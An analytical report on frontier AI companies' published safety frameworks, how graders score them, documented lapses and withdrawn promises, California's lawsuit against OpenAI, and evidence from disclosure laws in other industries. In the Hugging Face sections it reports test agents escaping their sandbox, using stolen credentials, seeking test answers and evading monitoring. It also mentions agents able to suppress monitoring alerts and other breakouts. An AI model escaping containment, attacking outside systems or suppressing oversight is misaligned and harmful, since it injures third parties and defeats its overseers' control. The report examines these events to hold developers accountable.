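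*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures what developers disclose about their models, including training data, environmental impact and risks. The average score was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). IBM scored 95, according to AIGazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Neither shared any information about its models' risks or the steps it took to reduce them, according to a longer Stanford HAI article, also titled *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

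The low scores matter here because outsiders can't check safeguards that a company never describes. The high scores are less informative, since a company can earn many points for openness about its training data and still make vague promises about safety.

### Which versions the graders read

Companies revise these documents so often that every grade describes a version that is at least partly out of date.

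| Study | What it graded | Changes since then |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, December 2025 | Twelve frameworks, including Anthropic's from May 2025 and Google's from September 2025 | Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times |
| Coggins and colleagues, September 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April 2025 | OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 |
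| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Evidence available by 3 June 2026 | Anthropic revised its policy in July and gave METR staff more access in October |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, December 2025 | One model per company, such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3 | Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models |

By SaferAI's criteria, Anthropic's rewritten policy is weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The old policy scored 50% for its commitment to halt development, the highest score any company got, but Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's newer policy lets external reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

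The Future of Life Institute's panel gave more weight to the loss. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index also criticises OpenAI, Google and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

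### Do advocacy groups grade fairly?

Some graders want companies to slow down or stop developing more powerful AI, and a company could reasonably ask whether any document would satisfy them. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. It lists this indicator under information sharing, but agreeing with a campaign has little to do with how openly a company shares information. The indicator is one of ten in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would make up only a sixtieth of the overall grade, and it doesn't affect the grade for safety frameworks.

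Collman, Rogero and Brewer apply a stricter standard in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They fault five older frameworks, including OpenAI's from 2023, because none gives an acceptable level of residual risk or a process for estimating probabilities. They want numerical estimates even for dangers that nobody has thought of, and even if those estimates are guesses.

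A guess about an unimagined danger could easily mislead readers who take it for a measurement. It's also hard to think of a framework that would persuade these critics to accept building superintelligence. But anyone can check their complaint about residual risk by reading the documents, and SaferAI found much the same gap in newer versions.

Companies' scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's earlier *AI Safety Policies* measured companies against a list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave them 34% and 18%. Both put Anthropic well ahead, so the order may be more reliable than the percentages, but it can change too. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google, partly because Google used more optional wording, while the Future of Life Institute placed Google above Meta.

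SaferAI says that low scores may be natural in a young field, since other industries have had decades to develop their methods. The scores allow a rough test of this explanation. The median company falls 82 points short of full marks. The field's youth is a good explanation for 46 of those points, which are for things no company has yet managed, but the other 36 are for practices that at least one of the twelve companies has already written into its framework.

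Those 36 points may not all be easy to get. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. A company with less capable models can promise strict measures more easily, because it is less likely to have to carry them out. Still, any developer could easily define "severe harm" or name the person who makes a decision.

### Two sentences from OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a promise that outsiders can check fairly well. OpenAI says that for major deployments it will publish information that includes "the scope of testing performed, capability evaluations for each Tracked Category" and its reasons for releasing the model.

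OpenAI tracks three categories, so a reader can check the system card for a new flagship model for three sets of results. If the cybersecurity results were missing, even readers who disagreed on other matters would agree that they were missing. The UK government asked for this kind of agreement in 2023. The promise is still weak in places, because OpenAI decides which deployments are "major" and a poor test would count as an evaluation, though the public could at least see that the test was poor.

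Another sentence in the same framework is almost impossible to check. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group will "strive to recommend further actions that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI promised only that the group would strive to recommend targeted measures that are no more disruptive than necessary. The group could defend a three-month delay to a model by saying that nothing gentler would have worked, or a small change to a filter by calling it targeted. Even a plainly excessive recommendation wouldn't show that the group had failed to strive. Outsiders also don't normally see the recommendations, so they can't compare them with the promise.

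OpenAI could keep the same procedure and make a more useful promise about it, such as this invented one:

> If OpenAI's leadership rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, we will say so in the model's system card and give the reason.

A reader of the system card couldn't tell whether OpenAI had left out a rejection, but an auditor could by comparing the card with the group's records. An employee who knew of a rejection could tell too.

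### Why enforcement may reward vague promises

A legal duty to keep promises gives a company a reason to promise less and can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. For example, a developer that promises to contain serious incidents within four hours and misses that deadline once in 20 incidents has broken its framework, while a slower rival that promised only to act "promptly" probably has not.

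The fine alone is a weak incentive for large developers. In California, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. A company's lawyers may worry more about private lawsuits and news reports that the company broke its own safety policy.

There is some evidence that the wording has become vaguer. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework included a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google had defined one threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration in progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. In September 2025, it removed the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates". SaferAI lowered scores because of both changes.

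These revisions are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Both came before SB 53 took effect. The companies may have anticipated the law, but they may also have wanted more freedom to keep up with competitors. SaferAI adds that a company can learn that an old commitment was badly designed, or simplify its public wording while its internal practice improves. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

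Companies can also separate their legal obligations from their more ambitious promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy, and SaferAI chose to grade the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI likewise has one framework for its legal duties and another for preparedness. If the duty to comply covers only the legal document, a company could reduce its risk of fines by keeping that document vague and making its precise commitments in the voluntary one. Separate documents can also have an innocent explanation, since the law requires companies to cover particular topics. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also limits what a company can safely say in its voluntary policy.

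Part of the difficulty is that the frameworks have two purposes. Companies use them to learn how to manage unfamiliar risks, which requires room to change course, and outsiders use them to judge the companies, which requires firm commitments. SaferAI thinks current frameworks suit learning better than accountability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform early AI policy. Legislators therefore attached penalties to a type of document that companies had developed partly as an experiment.

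### What could make promises more specific

Minimum content rules are the most direct remedy, but they have to do more than list topics. A company can cover "incident response" in a sentence that commits it to nothing. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" helps a little, although a long description can still be vague. A better rule would require companies to specify a test, a result that triggers action, a deadline and a named role for each major threshold.

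Companies could still satisfy a rule requiring numerical limits by choosing weak ones. xAI's limit, for example, is a dishonesty rate below 50% on an honesty test. But journalists can criticise that limit much more easily than a promise to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", and legislators could later tighten it.

A standard template would make omissions easier to see. If every framework had a box for the time limit on containing an incident, readers could find the empty boxes in minutes. The documents already have enough in common to make this practical. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared, and measures to protect the model from theft in eleven. But it also found substantial differences. NVIDIA and Cohere, for example, emphasise risks in particular fields of use over purely catastrophic ones. A template would need space for such differences, or companies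 would fill in the boxes and stop looking for dangers that don't fit any of them.

External review can help even when the public wording is loose, because a reviewer with access to internal records can see what the company does. SaferAI gives credit for external review on some criteria for this reason. How much a review helps depends heavily on what the reviewer is asked to judge. An auditor who only checks compliance with a promise to take "appropriate" action can do little more than confirm that someone at the company thought the action was appropriate. METR's reviewers could disagree with Anthropic about a threshold because they judged the evidence and reasoning as well as the procedure.

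Comparing companies counters the legal incentive to be vague most directly, because vague commitments can lower a company's rating. SaferAI, for example, scores "we may consider" lower than "we will". Its score for Meta rose from 14% to 22% in a year, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta published its framework during that time, but the rating may have had little to do with the decision, because Meta had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish one.

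SaferAI warns that ratings could also encourage companies to make impressive promises that they don't intend to keep. Legal enforcement helps with this problem, because a company that breaks a promise can be fined if someone proves the breach. Ratings would still help by discouraging vague promises, but at present they are a weaker deterrent than the law because a low grade leads only to bad publicity.

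## Do companies keep to what they publish, and what happens when they do not?

Companies have kept some of their published promises, failed to keep others and withdrawn a few. Those failures have usually led to nothing worse than bad publicity. No court has yet ruled that a frontier developer broke its own safety policy. The record consists mostly of lapses companies admitted, deadlines they visibly missed, and allegations they deny.

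### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, publish reports on significant new ones, and protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model.

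*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric based on the eight commitments to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they did what they promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

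A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found bad security. Companies have good reasons to keep security details private, but they could still publish an auditor's statement that the protections exist. The commitments didn't require such proof, and most had no deadlines. The scores therefore don't show whether a company broke its word or kept it without publishing evidence, and a low score carried no penalty.

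### Anthropic's list of its own lapses

In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of its first review of whether it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had finished one set of evaluations three days late. The policy had also left unclear how and where Anthropic should record changes to its provisional tests. In some tests, Anthropic might have got slightly better results from the models with standard techniques, such as having them reason step by step. That lapse matters more than the delay, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can make the model look safer than it is.

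Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations. It also concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better way to track compliance. The new version of the policy allowed six months between full assessments, up from three. There may have been good reasons for the longer interval, but it's a little awkward for a company to extend a deadline after missing it.

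Outsiders could not have discovered the late evaluations, because they don't see Anthropic's testing schedule. By admitting to something so minor, the company gave readers some reason to believe it was looking for lapses, but they still could not tell whether the list was complete. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not covered its contractors' chats for eleven months, a much more serious lapse than anything on the 2024 list.

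### Promises that Anthropic changed

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections that its policy required. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the policy's security standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

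The change from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, was much larger. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that less careful rivals would carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone.

GovAI partly defended the new policy. A decent argument for that side is that a promise the company no longer expects to keep misleads everyone who relies on it, so withdrawing it openly is better than leaving it in place and finding an excuse later. Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust, because if a company can drop a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, people have little reason to rely on the next one.

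Mowshowitz's objection seems the stronger of the two. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause would always be most useful when they were close behind, which is also when pausing would hurt the company most. Its reasons for dropping the promise would have been equally good reasons for not making it. Still, there is no public evidence that Anthropic had reached the point where the old policy required a pause, so it withdrew the promise without breaking it.

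The change drew criticism, and harsher comments in at least one safety index. Outsiders could criticise it only because both versions were public. If the promise to pause had been only in an internal manual, Anthropic could have deleted it without outsiders noticing.

### Late documents

A missing document is the easiest breach for an outsider to detect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is a short report on a model's tests and limits. Google had promised under the White House commitments to publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant new models.

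Journalists noticed the missing card within days. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It was unclear whether the commitments covered "experimental" models, but the public could already use this one, and it could harm them as easily as a finished product could. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Experts complained that it lacked detail, and Google later published a fuller account. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit, but nobody had the power to fine the company for the delay.

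xAI missed a date that it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed. xAI published the framework on 20 August, more than three months late. Because xAI had named a period, there was nothing to argue about.

In both episodes the company eventually produced the document. Public pressure may have helped, but both companies had already said they would publish, so it's hard to know how much difference the critics made.

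### The Midas Project's first complaint

Since January 2026, a company that violates its published framework can also be violating California's SB 53. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of doing so several times, and OpenAI denies it.

The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

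OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy.

This defence has two problems. OpenAI clarified the rule in the same document that applied it to a new product, so readers couldn't object to the interpretation before OpenAI relied on it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original text didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model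 had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI complied if its reading of the framework is correct and the model lacked autonomy. A court would have to settle both questions, and the second is partly scientific. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

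### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's September complaint is much easier to follow. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model in four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

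OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the system cards for these releases do not mention the tiers. Twelve ratings are therefore missing, one in each of the four categories for each release.

Anyone can check this in a few minutes by looking for the tiers in the system cards. The omission also matters for safety. OpenAI did assess the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had just put OpenAI in the news.

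OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This does not explain why the tiers are missing. OpenAI may have assigned them internally, in which case it could argue that it kept its promise to rate the models. It would still have to explain why it did not publish the ratings, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

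No public finding has followed either complaint. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, so the three releases could cost OpenAI up to $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or up to $12 million if it counted each missing rating. Publishing the tiers would cost far less, so the omission is puzzling. It may have been an oversight, or the company may not have wanted to commit to the safeguards that a high tier would require.

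### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models, with safeguards reduced to see the full extent of what the models could do. The agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

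Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives the state's figures for the attack. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

The damage was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that Hugging Face thought they were looking for the test answers. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products.

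OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In August it published a technical report and an independent report it had commissioned, and in September it adopted its procedure for disclosing misaligned behaviour. On 25 September it announced a pause in training its most capable models. According to the state, the pause ended on 1 October.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's announcement. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profits filed against five AI companies on 12 November, alleges further cases in which agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

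### How safety assurances became evidence

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

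Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the state, OpenAI removed safeguards during testing and, for weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

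Much of the material for this argument comes from OpenAI's own publications.

| What OpenAI published | How the state uses it |
|---|---|
| Assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments | As statements that misled customers and the public |
| A call for continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework | As a standard that OpenAI allegedly failed to meet |
| Warnings, over nearly a decade, about cyberattacks that use AI | As evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger |
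| An October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts | As a sign that its supervision was still unreliable |

The state's use of the warnings could make companies more reluctant to publish honest threat models. Describing a danger in detail helps users and researchers, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. However, a company that had kept quiet about the danger while promising that its tests were secure would look worse if its internal emails came out.

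"Robust" is a loose word, and OpenAI could argue that a robust system can still fail. It could also argue that an assurance about its general practice doesn't promise that every test environment will hold. The state would probably answer that a system that misses two and a half days of attacks isn't robust in any ordinary sense. A specific promise, such as that a person will review every alert within an hour, would leave both sides less to argue about.

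*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the case on the forum LessWrong, compares California's lawsuit with those of other states. Most of the others focus on ChatGPT's users, whom OpenAI allegedly deceived by hiding the incidents and what they meant for the safety of its models. California treats the owners of the hacked systems and the public as the victims, so its case is relevant to the many people an AI product can harm even if they have never used it.

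California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, repair the nuisance, return any money it gained unfairly and give up the profits. Vinyas finds the requested order somewhat vague, while some other states have asked for specific rules on disclosing incidents, or for a halt to new models until outsiders verify the safeguards.

The state also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000. Counting every misleading communication as a violation could produce a much larger sum. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, in a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

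The case is at an early stage, and the state's claims remain allegations. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's summary, expects the case to move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, which would apply before the trial.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

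At least part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Some of the other incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may still have been investigating others, since its disclosure procedure allows more time for complex cases. It may also have used a broader definition of an incident when it answered the state than when it decided what to publish. The figure of 27 would be misleading only if OpenAI had presented it as a complete count.

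Outsiders can't check any of these explanations without a list of the incidents. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them and answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a court agrees, this could be the most damaging part of the case. A company can publish a good deal about the incidents it selects and still resist questions about the rest, but under Bovens's definition, it is accountable only if outsiders can ask those questions.

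OpenAI responded that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, citing its two reports, its notices to the organisations affected, its stronger safeguards and its disclosure procedure (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It says it will keep working constructively with the Attorney General, and that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

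OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out has some merit as an objection to the state's priorities, given the other breakouts. But it doesn't answer the claim of deception, because OpenAI's statements about its monitoring could be false regardless of how its competitors behaved. The steps it took after July are better evidence of how it behaves now than of whether its earlier statements were true.

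OpenAI could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing a paragraph that gave the total, how it counted, and how many cases it was still investigating. It would then have disclosed the "27 of more than 80" figure itself instead of leaving the state to discover it.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

California's new AI law, SB 53, had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The state says the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The agents stole five datasets and hurt nobody, which falls far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his stricter bill, thinks it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law.

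Constantin, citing Politico, reports that SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident, so OpenAI made it public even though that law did not require it to. In August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

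OpenAI's proposed definition of those incidents covers conduct that could get past an outsider's security and compromise that outsider's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The definition would apparently not cover an attack that stayed inside the company, though such an attack can be just as good a warning that the developer is losing control of its models.

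California's complaint does not appear to rely on SB 53, even though the state alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies. The caption names only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law, and SB 53 is not among the claims that Vinyas lists.

One possible reason is that the monitoring requirement the state cites comes from the Preparedness Framework, not from the framework OpenAI wrote for its legal duties. The state might first have had to argue about which of them SB 53 makes binding. Consumer law avoids that argument because it applies to misleading statements wherever a company makes them, including in blog posts. A company that keeps its ambitious promises out of its legal framework may therefore gain less protection than it hopes.

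### What publication contributed

The table separates what companies have admitted from what others allege. It also covers whether anyone outside the company could have recognised the problem without its published promise.

| Case | Status | Who noticed | What followed | Recognisable without the published promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late evaluations, 2024 | Admitted | Anthropic | A longer interval and better tracking | No |
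| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Withdrawn openly | Readers of the new policy | Criticism | No |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Late, though Google called the release experimental | Journalists | A short report, then a fuller one | The gap, but not the breach |
| xAI's framework, 2025 | Deadline missed | The Midas Project | Publication in August | No |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Alleged and denied | The Midas Project | No public finding | No |
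| OpenAI's missing risk tiers, 2026 | Tiers absent from the system cards; breach denied | The Midas Project | No public finding | No |
| OpenAI's test security, 2026 | Attack admitted, deception alleged | Hugging Face | Lawsuit | The attack, but not the alleged deception |

Outsiders could tell from a published promise alone that a company had broken it only when the company had promised to publish something, because they could see that a document or a rating was missing. Evidence about promises on internal conduct came from Anthropic's own review, the victim of an attack or a subpoena, and sometimes it comes from employees. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The public could not measure how much the team received, but the following May Fortune reported, citing sources familiar with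 the team, that it had never received anything close to that amount.

Many more breaches may have gone unnoticed, and kept promises attract less attention, so the record can't show how often companies keep their word. One kept promise that did get some attention comes from outside the safety frameworks. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's Attorney General as part of its restructuring. One condition gave its non-profit foundation a year to appoint a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical website, acknowledges that OpenAI met the condition about six weeks early, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026.

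This promise had a deadline and an obvious test. It was also part of an agreement with a public official, and OpenAI could not change it alone the way a company can change its own safety framework. But OpenAI did no more than the text required. Even after the appointment, only two of the foundation's eleven directors did not sit on both boards.

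## What has safety disclosure achieved in other industries?

The AI cases are too few to show whether publication makes companies safer, and there is no similar group of companies that published nothing to compare them with. Other industries offer better evidence. For decades, governments have made restaurants, mines and banks disclose unflattering information. These rules often applied first to one county or one kind of firm, so researchers could compare those that had to disclose with those that didn't.

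### How disclosure can change what a company does

A published safety record can drive away a company's customers or investors. Victims and public officials can use it in court, as California is doing with OpenAI's assurances. Regulators can use it to decide where to inspect and which rules to write. A safety officer who has asked for a repair for years may get it approved when the company is about to publish the figures. Writing the record may also lead managers to notice a problem, even if nobody outside the company reads it.

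*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes disclosure as a chain of events in which a law makes a company disclose something, readers take it in and change what they do, and the company notices and responds. The chain breaks easily. People tend to ignore information unless they can absorb it quickly and it reaches them when they are already making a decision. The company may also misread the response. For example, a cereal maker may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers want less sugar.

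Companies sometimes act before the public can respond to the information they disclose. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. But people can also use the information in ways that don't serve the law's purpose. Congress introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but some dieters used them to cut calories without cutting saturated fat.

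Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure laws by how far they had changed behaviour in the intended direction.

| Rating | What organisations disclose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | Company finances | Investors and analysts use the reports routinely, and managers watch how they react |
| Highly effective | Restaurant hygiene grades | Diners favoured cleaner restaurants |
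| Highly effective | Mortgage lending by race, sex, income and area | Community groups and regulators pressed banks to lend more fairly |
| Moderately effective | Nutrients in packaged food | Some shoppers changed their habits, but most didn't |
| Moderately effective | Releases of toxic chemicals | Reported releases fell, partly because firms changed their accounting |
| Moderately effective | Chemical hazards at work | Some employers switched to safer chemicals |
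| Ineffective | Patient safety in hospitals | Few patients knew about the reports or used them |
| Ineffective | Plans to close a factory | Workers got 60 days' notice but few new options |

The mortgage law is the most encouraging example for AI because it didn't depend on ordinary customers reading anything. Community groups studied the lending figures and used them to confront particular banks. The banks had to listen, since regulators considered their lending records when they asked to merge. A few expert readers can be enough if they have some power over the company or someone with power listens to them. The Midas Project already reads AI companies' documents this closely, but so far its complaints have not led to any public finding.

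These ratings are judgements about the research available in 2004. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the analysis to eighteen policies and found that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive. The evidence for one of its best examples has since become much less certain.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county had voted to make restaurants post a card in the window with the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Restaurants were already being inspected, so the change was a good test of what publishing the results adds.

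*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined restaurant inspection scores with tax records of individual restaurants' revenue and with hospital admissions across California. It found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

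The hospital result mattered because the rise in scores could also have come from inspectors grading more generously once a bad grade could cost an owner money. It also made the cards famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified.

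Ho and colleagues were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle and wanted to know how large an effect to expect, not to refute the earlier finding. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grade cards arrived, and was fading by 1998.

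Admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 17% in Los Angeles after it introduced grade cards. They fell by the same proportion in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those other counties, it wrongly showed an effect of grades there too. They also found that the original model omitted a term needed to let food-borne illness follow its own trend outside Los Angeles. When they added that term and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

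Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. A chain might, for instance, raise its standards everywhere, but Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found nothing significant. The outbreak seems the more likely explanation.

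The cards may still have prevented illness, but nobody knows whether they did. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues note that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions. They did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue, so restaurants probably did respond to the grades.

The grades can also be unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among inspectors in New York. An AI company's published test scores could similarly improve without any change in how often its product harms someone.

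How a grade reaches people also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received the warning were less likely to get a second one. A deployer could similarly put its most important limitation on the screen where users connect their mailbox.

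### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The federal mine inspectorate had been publishing the same violations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, so the rule gave investors no new information.

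*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't. After the rule took effect, violations per inspection hour fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines gave up some output for safety.

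The main reason to doubt this result is that public anger over the disaster may have put more pressure on large, well-known companies than on small private ones, so the large companies might have improved without the rule. But Christensen and colleagues found no difference in trends between the two groups before 2010, and both groups had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents and applied to every mine. These checks make the result fairly convincing. However, owners report injuries themselves, and an owner under scrutiny has more reason to leave some out.

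Investors may be part of the explanation. When inspectors found an imminent danger, affected owners generally had to announce it within four business days. Their shares then fell by an average of 0.41%, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in these companies, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment.

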